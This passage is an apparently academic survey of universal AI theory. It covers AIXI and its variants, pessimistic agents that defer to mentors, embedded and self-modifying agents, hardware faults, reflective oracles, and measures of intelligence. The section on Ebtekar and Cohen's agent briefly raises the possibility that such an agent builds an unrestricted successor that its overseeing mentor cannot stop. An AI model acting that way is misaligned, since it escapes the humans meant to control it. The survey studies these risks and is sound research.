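Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, addressed that gap. Their agent considers its most probable models of the world, taking enough of them to cover a fraction $\beta$ of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It defers to a mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every option has a worst case of 0. For any event $E$ that a program can detect within set limits on time and memory, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ before the mentor has done so is at least

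$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment, and $c_E$ is the weight of a certain alternative environment relative to it. This alternative matches the true environment until $E$ happens, and then every reward is 0. It is the reverse of the environment in the previous proof, where the untried plan led to permanent bliss. Until $E$ happens, no observation can tell the alternative from the truth, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it on the list and avoids $E$.

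The designer doesn't need to know what $E$ is, but the required pessimism can be extreme. If $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is 0.001, then $\beta$ must be 0.99999 to keep the chance of failure below 1%. The agent can still improve on its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

Like Mentee, this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor. For both agents, that result holds only in the limit and does not show how much reward they lose while learning. Regret, a stricter measure, is the total shortfall in reward compared with another policy that starts from the same position. Without help, no agent can keep regret low in every environment, because an untried action may lead to lasting reward or lasting ruin, as in Hutter's example with two environments. *Delegative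 Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for an agent that can delegate to an advisor, but only for a finite number of candidate environments, each with finitely many states.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended such results to infinitely many states. They assume that the agent can measure how similar two states are, and that what it learns in one carries over to similar ones. Their agent asks for help when a state is unlike those it knows, and both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than time. The growth is slow only when states have few dimensions. With $n$ dimensions and $T$ steps, the regret bound grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For ten dimensions and a million steps, the bound is about 530,000, ignoring constants, which is more than half the reward available.

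### An agent with something to lose

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) returned to the universal prior. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent also considers a reward of $-L$ possible, where $L$ is large. It normally follows the policy with the highest expected reward. If that policy's value drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. If a situation brings probability $p$ of receiving $-L$ forever, its value is at most $1 - (L+1)p$. With $L = 999$, a probability of 0.002 is enough to make the agent defer to the mentor. The universal prior assigns such probabilities whenever something new happens, because a short program can describe a world that behaves normally until that kind of event first occurs and then turns bad. Good experience with familiar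 actions therefore lowers the agent's estimate of the risk only for those actions. Ebtekar and Cohen note that they could get the same effect by giving the value $-L$ to rewards that a semimeasure leaves undefined, a version of Wyeth and Hutter's worst-case rule.

They prove that the agent will never be the first to trigger an event $E$, such as a catastrophe, if

$$L \geq 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event and $C$ is a constant. The mentors may still trigger it, so the guarantee is only as good as they are. The agent also learns to do at least as well as the best mentor at almost all steps, while consulting mentors less and less often.

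Both guarantees can require the mentors to take over often. Each extra bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the required $L$, so a catastrophe that takes 100 bits to describe needs an $L$ above $10^{30}$. The bound on the expected number of safety handovers grows in proportion to $L$. The mentors also take over at random times to explore, and the rate of these takeovers falls slowly. Under the schedule in the proof, with a discount factor of 0.9, they would still be choosing about one action in five after a million steps, and about one in 30 after a billion.

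Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad. The rule that prevents catastrophes also prevents any achievement that is simple to describe but beyond every mentor. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without this restriction, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

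## What AIXI can and cannot believe about its own hardware

The agents in the previous section may fall into traps, but they always calculate correctly. If AIXI ran on a physical machine, heat or radiation could disturb its calculations. No real machine can run AIXI, but a program that approximates it could inherit AIXI's assumptions about itself.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, develops the comparison between AIXI and a video-game player, who never has to think about himself because he is optimising the game and not the brain he uses to play it. Fox's *Anvil Problem* is named for the worry that an agent like AIXI would see no harm in dropping an anvil on its own head. Fox grants that the missing self-model can be seen as a detail that any abstraction leaves out, but considers a self-model essential for building a real agent.

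### The charge and the reply

The charge is based on the term $\max_a v_t(ha)$ in AIXI's equations, which builds in the assumption that AIXI's own rule will choose every later action. No evidence about the world can change that assumption.

Critics conclude that AIXI would not give up even a small reward to protect its processor from a cosmic ray. It might notice that the contents of a memory chip match its own calculations, but it would still expect to go on calculating after someone wiped the chip.

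AIXI's defenders reply that its hypotheses include detailed simulations of physics. If AIXI controls a robot with a camera and there is a mirror in the room, it can learn that the camera supplies its observations and that motors carry out its actions. It can also learn that its actions will have no effect if the motors' cable is cut. If a broken robot earns no reward, AIXI has a reason to keep the robot intact.

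This reply works for damage to the camera and the motors, but damage to the processor is harder to represent. AIXI can consider a world in which its outputs stop having any effect at some step and another program controls the motors from then on, which is close to the idea of being modified. But the other program has to be computable, so it can't be AIXI itself, and closer approximations to AIXI may need longer descriptions, which have less prior weight. AIXI would also have to find this hypothesis probable before the first modification, because afterwards it may be too late to act on it.

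Other agents also face the last difficulty, as Hutter's example with two environments showed. A guardian could protect the machine until the agent has learned enough.

### A trade that requires new code

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), devised a game in which AIXI loses even though nothing damages its machine. The player's robot, Rob, starts in the home cell with cargo worth \$1, and another robot, Omega, starts in the neighbouring cell with cargo worth \$100. After five steps, the player scores the total value of the cargo held by robots in the home cell.

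Omega will drop its cargo at the third step if Rob has committed to dropping its own. Rob's program is too large for Omega to simulate, so Omega reads only the first eight registers of Rob's memory. To show the commitment, those registers must contain a short program that will drop the cargo and do nothing else on that turn. The other registers are free, so Rob can use them to store a second program that takes over after the trade, picks up the \$100 and goes home.

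If Rob runs AIXI(t,l), Hutter's computable version of AIXI, he never gets the \$100, however long he trains on the game, although a short program written for this one game wins easily. AIXI(t,l)'s decisions go only to an output register, and its program runs again unchanged at every step, so it cannot put the registers in the order Omega requires. AIXI itself would fail for the same reason in a world with a machine that could run it.

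Orseau and Ring's self-modifying agent could also win, because each of its actions includes a choice of its next program. Once it knew the rules, it would install the short program with an instruction to restore the old one after the trade. This is like the Simpleton Gambit, except that the agent can get its old program back.

One objection is that the game tests the agent's wiring, not its intelligence. A robot that cannot turn right will fail any task that requires a right turn, and here nobody has connected AIXI(t,l)'s output to its program registers. Soares agrees that this is why AIXI(t,l) fails. Hutter proved that AIXI(t,l) is superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length, but the game shows that this result does not carry over to an agent whose code affects the outcome. Connecting the output to the registers would not restore the result, because the theorems about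 AIXI(t,l) would no longer apply once the agent rewrote itself. An inexperienced agent would also probably replace its program with a useless one.

A more constructive objection is that AIXI(t,l) could run on a virtual machine. The computer would treat each of its outputs as a program, run that program until it stopped, and then reload AIXI(t,l) from a backup. The designer would use a programming language in which every program eventually stops and none can touch the backup. AIXI(t,l) would then exchange actions and observations as usual, the theorems about it would still hold, and it could learn to write the program that Omega wants to see.

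This seems to answer the trading game, provided Omega allows the backup. But it works by moving AIXI(t,l)'s code to another place that the designer assumes nothing can reach. If the world altered the backup, AIXI(t,l) would again be unable to represent the change.

### Heat and radiation

An agent's hardware can also matter when nobody reads its code. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses another of Soares's games, in which an agent may take one prize from a box or run a very long computation to crack the box open and take all ten. A thermometer in the box detects heat from the agent's processor and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot.

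Wyeth does not find this example convincing. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, it will learn which ones produce heat. If it has no such control, the game is unfair to it, though with experience it could still predict that it would heat up.

In Wyeth's improved version, overheating makes the hardware take actions the agent did not intend. In a similar case, which Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its processor.

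Suppose the robot earns 0.5 by working in the corridor. In a radioactive room it earns 1 if it cleans and 0 if it smashes the equipment, and the radiation makes it smash the equipment 60% of the time. Its expected reward for going in is therefore 0.4, so it should stay in the corridor.

Whether AIXI learns this depends on where the fault occurs. If the radiation affects the motors, AIXI sends the command "clean" and its history records "clean" followed by a reward of 0. It soon learns that "clean" is worth only 0.4 in such rooms. If the radiation affects the processor, the machine outputs "smash", and the history records "smash" followed by 0. This only confirms what AIXI already knew, that smashing equipment is a bad idea. In Wyeth's words, "For AIXI, deliberation crowds out prediction". AIXI still values the room at 1 because it plans to clean, so it keeps going back.

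Wyeth and Hutter's fix, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI, recalculates at every step what the agent would have chosen at each earlier step. If the agent would have chosen "clean" but the machine smashed the equipment, the agent attributes the difference to the environment. After enough visits, it values the room at 0.4 and stays out. Orseau and Ring's test for forged memories also compares the record with the policy, but a mismatch in their test shows that the record is false. In this case the record is true, and the mismatch arises because the radiation altered the decision.

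Fox's entry mentions an argument that carefully redefining how AIXI behaves after actions it would not have chosen may solve the anvil problem in practice. The method depends on occasional faults that the agent survives. If the radiation permanently replaced the program, the hardened agent would no longer exist to do the recalculation.

### Predicting actions and observations together

Hardened AIXI still treats its decisions as coming from outside the world. A more direct way to put the agent into the world is to have each hypothesis predict the agent's actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They found that researchers usually assumed this design would fail, but that nobody seemed to have analysed it in detail.

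Let $\xi_J$ be the universal mixture over complete sequences of actions and observations. After history $h$ and action $a$, joint AIXI predicts the next observation with

$$\xi_J(o \mid ha) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid ha)\,\nu(o \mid ha), \qquad w(\nu \mid ha) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(ha)}{\xi_J(ha)}$$

In AIXI, only observations change the weights of the hypotheses. Here the action changes them too, because each hypothesis $\nu$ also assigns a probability to the action.

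For example, suppose two hypotheses are equally probable. Under the first, the agent pulls the left lever with probability 0.9 and every reward is 1. Under the second, it pulls the left lever with probability 0.1 and every reward is 0. Neither lever affects the reward, so AIXI values both at 0.5. Joint AIXI values the left lever at 0.9 and the right one at 0.1, because pulling the left lever would be evidence for the first hypothesis. This reasoning is called evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an action's value depends only on what it causes, so the two levers are equally good.

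Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn an environment that repeats each of the agent's actions back to it as the next observation. AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. But there is an infinite sequence of actions for which joint AIXI infinitely often gives the correct echo a probability below some fixed number less than 1. If that number were 0.9, then after 50 such lapses the probability it had given to the whole sequence of echoes would be at most $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Over time this probability goes to zero.

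The proof treats the actions as if an adversary had chosen them, because useful guarantees about joint AIXI's actions are hard to find. Its own policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so no hypothesis is guaranteed to describe what it does. The harmful sequence cannot be computable. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce it, so the theorem leaves open whether the agent would behave well in reasonable environments.

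Once rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1, $\xi_J$ learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the observations never stop. Nobody has proved a similar result for stochastic environments, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely to hold.

None of these theorems concerns damage to the agent's machine. Joint AIXI's hypotheses can describe a processor that makes errors in a radioactive room, because they predict the machine's actions. But when joint AIXI plans, it assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, so it ignores the predicted errors and walks into the room.

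### Self-AIXI

An agent that uses its predictions about itself when it plans would avoid that mistake. Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, designed such an agent, though their purpose was to replace some of AIXI's exhaustive planning with learning. Self-AIXI has two separate mixtures, $\xi$ over environments and $\zeta$ over policies that it might be following. Where AIXI's equations take the value of the best next action, Self-AIXI averages over the actions it expects to take. With discount factor $\gamma$, its value for an action is

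$$v(ha) = \sum_o \xi(o \mid ha)\,\Big[\,r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \zeta(a' \mid hao)\, v(haoa')\,\Big]$$

Self-AIXI chooses its current action to maximise value and predicts its later actions from its past behaviour. If its policy class includes "clean, but smash the equipment 60% of the time in radioactive rooms", it can learn that it behaves this way, and it will stay in the corridor. It can therefore represent a change to its decisions, although it treats the change as a habit rather than as damage. Like AIXI, it represents its destruction through its hypotheses about the environment.

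Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and reaches the same maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence. Wyeth criticises two of the assumptions behind the convergence proof. The first is that the agent's own policy belongs to the class of policies it considers, and Catt and colleagues give no example of this. The second concerns what the agent expects after actions it would not take, and Wyeth thinks it nearly assumes the conclusion.

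The "sink or swim" story shows what can go wrong without the second assumption. An agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to drown. Staying put is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. AIXI jumps in because it knows it will choose to swim. A self-predicting agent that gives itself only a 40% chance of swimming values the jump at 0.4 and stays on the beach, so it never finds out that it would have swum.

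These are the numbers from the radioactive room, where a value of 0.4 was correct. The agent avoids the room and stays on the beach because it does not take its future behaviour for granted. Wyeth suspects that some such trade-off is unavoidable.

### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI and Self-AIXI both have the problem that a universal agent is more powerful than anything in its own hypotheses. The same problem arises when a world contains a second AIXI, because the first AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, and no program can do exactly what the second one does. An agent's beliefs have a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability to the true world. AIXI's guarantees depend on this condition, so they do not apply in a world that contains a second AIXI.

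In 2015, researchers at MIRI found a way around the problem using a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary black box that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Given such a program and a number $p$, it indicates whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$.

The rules prevent a contradiction by letting the oracle answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer "yes" and the program would always output 0. If it were below, the oracle would answer "no" and the program would always output 1. The only consistent probability is exactly one half, where the oracle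 answers "yes" half the time and the program therefore outputs 1 half the time.

An agent that consults a reflective oracle can consider every world that a program with the same oracle could generate. The agent is itself such a program, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain exact copies of it. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. One attraction is that a limit computable reflective oracle exists, so a program can approximate the agent by repeatedly revising its guesses. Researchers have not shown that a program can approximate exact AIXI this way.

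Unlike AIXI, reflective AIXI can represent a world in which its outputs stop having any effect and an exact copy of it controls the motors instead. But the reflective oracle only enlarges the set of environments the agent considers possible. The agent still treats its actions as coming from outside the environment, so the oracle alone would not keep it out of the radioactive room.

### Wyeth's combination

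Wyeth combined the oracle with joint prediction and one-step planning. The agent, which Wyeth calls self-reflective AIXI, uses a joint mixture $\xi_J$ over all sequences of actions and observations that a program with the oracle can generate. It then chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi_J}\Big[\sum_{k \geq t} \gamma^{k} r_k \;\Big|\; ha\Big]$$

The expectation includes the agent's forecast of its own later actions, as in Self-AIXI. The agent is itself a program with access to the oracle, so it avoids the learning problem that joint AIXI faced. The choice between one joint mixture and Self-AIXI's two separate ones also matters much less. With the oracle, the two approaches assign every history probabilities within a constant factor of each other, so an agent using either one can learn whether its actions and its environment are linked.

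This agent can represent faults in its own decisions without modification. Wyeth models a fault as a rule that replaces the agent's chosen action with another. If a program with the oracle can compute this rule, the agent's predictions converge to the truth for the actions the machine actually takes. If the faults also give every action at least some fixed chance of occurring, the agent's estimate of each action's value becomes accurate, including the effect of later faults, because the faults cause it to try actions it might not choose.

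The agent still fails under one kind of fault, in which the hardware always swaps two actions. If it wants the first action, it chooses the first and gets the second every time. Hardened AIXI would learn to choose the second action to get the first. Wyeth accepts this failure on the grounds that the purpose of a decision theory is to identify the action the agent wants the machine to take.

With a reflective oracle, the probabilities of the next observation sum to 1, so there is no missing probability to represent death. The agent therefore has to represent its destruction as part of its history, for example as a reward of 0 at every later step.

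Wyeth also tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI would do nearly as well as AIXI in a deterministic environment if it was almost certain that it would keep following its own decision rule. Wyeth later added a note calling the theorem "currently broken", because the agent can underestimate the value of actions that it would not take. In "sink or swim", for example, an agent may be 99% sure that it follows its rule, and staying on the beach may be what the rule prescribes. Jumping would contradict that hypothesis, so the agent's forecast of what would happen in the water comes entirely from the other 1%. If those hypotheses predict that it drowns, it stays on the beach. Wyeth thinks a special kind of oracle might repair the proof, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

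### Agents that predict a whole universe

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops joint prediction into a larger theory, mainly to study agents that have to predict one another. The paper calls each hypothesis a universe because it describes the agent along with everything else. It uses either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which predicts universes that contain agents using the same inductor. Both give the agents a grain of truth, so the agents' predictions converge.

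The universal prior favors universes with short descriptions, so such an agent expects to meet others like itself. If the agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, the programs of two unrelated agents of that size add about 2,000 bits to a universe's description, while those of two copies add little more than 1,000. The agent's own choice is then evidence about what the others will choose.

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. For an agent that treats the other player's choice as independent of its own, defecting is always worth 1 more than cooperating. An agent that assigns probability 0.9 to the other player making the same choice as it does expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting, so it cooperates.

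The same reasoning can trap the agent. AIXI can get stuck if its prior makes it expect punishment for any departure from some policy. An embedded agent may instead take the departure as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and any environment, some prior beliefs make the agent follow exactly that policy. Because the agent never departs from it, it doesn't discover that its beliefs are wrong.

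They explicitly exclude the possibility that the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy, and list safe self-modification as an open problem. Their definitions suggest that whether an agent could predict its own malfunction would depend on how it plans. One version replaces its forecast of its own behaviour with the policy it is evaluating, so it assumes that it will stay in control, as AIXI does. Another plans a fixed number of steps ahead and relies on its self-forecast after that. Like Wyeth's agent, it could in principle predict that its machine will malfunction, but only after the steps it plans itself.

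Meulemans and colleagues also point out that all the agents have to share one oracle, whose answers are consistent because they were fixed in advance. Agents that different people built separately would have no such guarantee.

All these agents still have unlimited computing power. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with computational limits, because an agent with unlimited power has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad and never has to decide which thoughts are worth the effort. Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded framework includes such limits, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it assumes enough about the agent to be a useful theory of intelligence.

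## Measures of intelligence for agents that can be changed or destroyed

Orseau and Ring proposed their space-time embedded framework as a new definition of intelligence. They wanted to improve on the Legg–Hutter measure, the standard score for universal agents, which applies only to a policy that nothing can alter.

### How the Legg–Hutter measure scores a policy

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed the informal definitions of psychologists and AI researchers into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a number. The intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is

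$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\; v_\mu^\pi$$

where $\mu$ runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $v_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$. Because of the cap on total reward, the formula needs no horizon function. An environment that pays less and less over time already favours early rewards.

Two of Legg and Hutter's examples, plus a simpler third one, are enough to score two policies for an agent that can choose "up" or "down".

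- Steady: "down" pays $2^{-k}$ at step $k$, and "up" pays nothing.
- Alternating: an action pays $2^{-k}$ if it differs from the previous one.
- Slide: the agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there ("down") pays $2^{-k-4}$. Climbing ("up") pays nothing, but at the next step the agent slides back, whatever it does, and receives $2^{-k}$.

Suppose the shortest programs for these environments are 3, 4 and 5 bits long.

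| Environment | Weight | Always "down" | Alternate, starting with "up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1/8 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Alternating | 1/16 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Slide | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| Weighted total | | 0.127 | 0.083 |

The alternating policy earns more reward in two of the three environments, but the constant policy gets the higher score because it does better in the simplest one, which has the most weight. The full measure is a sum over infinitely many environments, and no program can compute it. AIXI has the highest possible score, essentially because it is defined to maximize it. A chess computer like Deep Blue scores very low because chess takes many bits to describe and the machine can do nothing else.

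*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the measure because environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. This happens because each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The measure is still used as an ideal, and it inspired the continuous scale of machine intelligence in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which has AIXI at the far end.

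### What an early death costs

Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty \$10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for a "yes" and loses it for a "no". An intelligent player soon says "yes" every time. But if the player says "yes" in the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" in that round and survive.

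Let each note be worth 1/20 of the total reward. A player who always says "yes" earns 0.60 in this game, and one who says "no" only in round 13 earns 0.95. Without the gun, they earn 1 and 0.95. Saying "no" in round 13 therefore gains 0.35 with the gun and loses 0.05 without it, so it raises the score only if the game with the gun has more than 1/7 of the weight of the game without it. A program that adds a gun in round 13 probably needs several more bits. With eight more, its relative weight is 1/256, and always saying "yes" scores higher. Legg and Hutter want this result, because they think an intelligent agent takes the actions most likely to succeed given what it knows, even if this sometimes kills it.

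Death therefore lowers the score only by the reward the agent would otherwise have collected. The same is true of the version in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which also admits semimeasures and adds nothing to the score for missing probability.

The environment cannot change the agent in either version. The policy $\pi$ is the same function at every step, so the sum contains no environment that edits the agent's code or slows its processor. The measure also leaves out the time and memory the agent uses. Legg and Hutter defend this omission by calling resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if such limits are unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to them, and if they can be avoided, it would be odd to deny that a vastly more powerful machine was intelligent. They add that nobody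 would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares their definition with that of Pei Wang, who takes the opposite view. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, so an agent with unlimited computing power would not count as intelligent.

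### How the universal machine determines the winner

The program lengths in the table depend on the universal machine that runs the programs. On another machine, the programs for the three environments might be 5, 3 and 4 bits long. The constant policy would then score 0.035 and the alternating one 0.094, so the ranking would reverse. Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machine was simple.

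Leike and Hutter proved that it can be as bad as possible. Take the usual universal mixture $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing. Now imagine an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and pays 0 forever once the agent departs from it. A new universal mixture gives this environment a large share of the weight:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

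While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to every observation, so no evidence can change their relative weights. Departing from $\pi$ earns no reward under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value under the mixture is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Following $\pi$ has the same value under both. An AIXI with this prior therefore follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $\pi$ is to do nothing, AIXI will do nothing for as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because fear of hell, the loss of all reward under $\nu$, keeps the agent following an arbitrary policy.

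Since $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the expected reward of $\pi$ under the mixture, the same construction undermines the measure. For any computable policy and any chosen margin, there is a universal machine on which the policy scores within that margin of the maximum. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter also give a mixture in which 99.9% of the weight belongs to an environment where the first action leads to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever. Under this mixture, every policy scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action.

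If the agent has a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, there is a universal Turing machine that makes all policies equally intelligent. It treats the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask that scrambles the agent's actions. All masks are equally probable, so the expected rewards do not depend on what the agent does.

Hutter's other guarantee for AIXI is that no policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is also uninformative, because Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property. For any policy and any alternative to it, some environment gives the policy a reward of 1 forever from the point where their actions first differ, and gives the alternative 0.

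The obvious defence is that these machines are contrived. The one with the masks has no program shorter than $m$ bits, which seems a fair reason to exclude it, but the dogmatic machine is harder to exclude. Requiring that an acceptable machine and a standard one be able to simulate each other with short programs may not exclude it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. For the standard machine to simulate the dogmatic one, the program has to describe the standard machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, and these descriptions can all be short if the doctrine is as simple as "do nothing". The requirement also leaves open which machine is the standard one. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, but found that the probability distribution he needed does not exist. Leike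 and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

### Bounded optimality

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had addressed the missing resource limits twelve years before Legg and Hutter's paper. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed that theorists should look for the best program instead of the best action. An architecture $M$ is a fixed interpreter that runs a program for one time step and then passes on whatever action is ready, or none. Let $L_M$ be the set of programs that fit on $M$, and let $V(l, M, E)$ be the expected utility of running program $l$ on $M$ across a set of environments $E$. A bounded-optimal agent runs

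$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

A perfectly rational chess player always makes the best move, but on a personal computer it would run out of time before finding it. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. At least one of these must have the best expected results under tournament rules, so this standard, unlike perfect play, can be met on the machine.

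A program that gives worse answers can be the better one if it gives them sooner. Russell and Subramanian consider an automated mail sorter that has to choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose one procedure takes 5 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.5, while another takes 7 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.7. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the first procedure finishes in time with probability 0.5, so its expected value is 0.25. The second finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected value is 0.21.

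Two features of the definition reappear in Orseau and Ring's work. First, the maximisation is over whole programs and happens once, before the agent starts. Second, the utility function is part of the designer's problem, and the winning program need not represent it. However, the definition still places the architecture outside the world, so a slow program may act too late, but the environment cannot damage the interpreter that runs it.

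### An agent with limited time and memory

Orseau and Ring combine the two definitions in the first of three stages. The agent may use at most $\tilde t$ computing steps per interaction and $\tilde l$ bits for its code and memory together. At each step, its current policy $\pi_t$ reads only the latest observation and outputs an action along with the policy for the next step, $\pi_{t+1}$. Anything the agent wants to remember has to be written into that next policy. Its value is

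$$v(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{a,\,\pi_{t+1}} \pi_t(a, \pi_{t+1} \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[\,w_t\,u(hao) + v(\pi_{t+1}, hao)\,\big]$$

and the optimal agent is the initial policy $\pi_1$, among all those within the limits, that has the highest value at the start. The weights $w_t$ come from the horizon function and add up to 1.

This equation averages over whatever the policy does, including its mistakes, whereas AIXI's takes a maximum at every step. If the policy runs out of time, the machine substitutes a default action. The designer maximises once, over $\pi_1$. No program can carry out this search exactly, because $\rho$ is a universal distribution, but the best policy is an ordinary program that runs within its limits. Like a Gödel machine, this program may rewrite any part of itself.

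### An agent stored in the environment

In the second stage, which Orseau and Ring call space embedding, the environment contains the agent's code and memory and can change both. The agent proposes its next policy, $\pi'_t$, and the environment returns the one that will run, $\pi_{t+1}$.

Separate actions and observations then become unnecessary. The environment can read an action from whatever the agent writes in its own memory, and can deliver an observation by writing there too. If $h$ is the record of everything up to and including $\pi_t$, the value is

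$$v(h) = \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h\pi'_t)\,\big[\,w_t\,u(h\pi'_t\pi_{t+1}) + v(h\pi'_t\pi_{t+1})\,\big]$$

An agent of this kind can in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or faster code. AIXI cannot represent such a change. A Gödel machine could accept new code from outside only through a special arrangement, such as one where outsiders submit a rewrite with a proof that it is useful.

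Orseau and Ring observe that once the environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement-learning agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent $\pi$, some environment checks for the text of $\pi$ and gives $\pi$ a reward of 0 forever and every other agent a reward of 1 forever.

In the standard model, an environment can also ruin an agent because of its first action. But it must then ruin every agent that takes that action, and an agent could avoid this by acting differently. Here, an environment can give full reward to one program and none to another that behaves identically and differs only in an unused line of code. Better reasoning cannot help the second program, because its reward doesn't depend on how it reasons.

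This rules out an agent that is best in every environment, but not one with the best weighted average. An environment that singles out one program has to contain a description of it. If the description takes 1,000 bits, the environment's weight is at most about $2^{-1000}$. Short environments can distinguish programs only by simple features, such as whether the code starts with a 0 or a 1, and for each one that favours programs starting with a 0, a similar one favours programs starting with a 1. How well these cancel out again depends on the universal machine.

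### An agent computed by the environment

An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs the space-embedded agent. In the third stage, space-time embedding, Orseau and Ring remove it and let the environment itself do the computing. The agent's policy then no longer needs its own term in the equation, because $\rho$ describes both how the world changes the agent and how the agent changes itself. With $h = \pi_1 \ldots \pi_t$, what remains is

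$$v(h) = \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h)\,\big[\,w_t\,u(h\pi_{t+1}) + v(h\pi_{t+1})\,\big], \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_{|\pi_1| \leq \tilde l} v(\pi_1)$$

There is no longer a time limit $\tilde t$, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. The length limit applies only to the initial program and represents the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. After the first step, the agent can grow if the environment allows it, and it can also improve the hardware it runs on.

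Orseau and Ring illustrate the equation with a cellular automaton such as John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are either live or dead. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. The initial policy is a square of $\tilde l$ cells, and the cells around it can start in any state. Orseau and Ring call a pattern within the square the agent's heart. Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can arrive from outside the square and destroy the heart.

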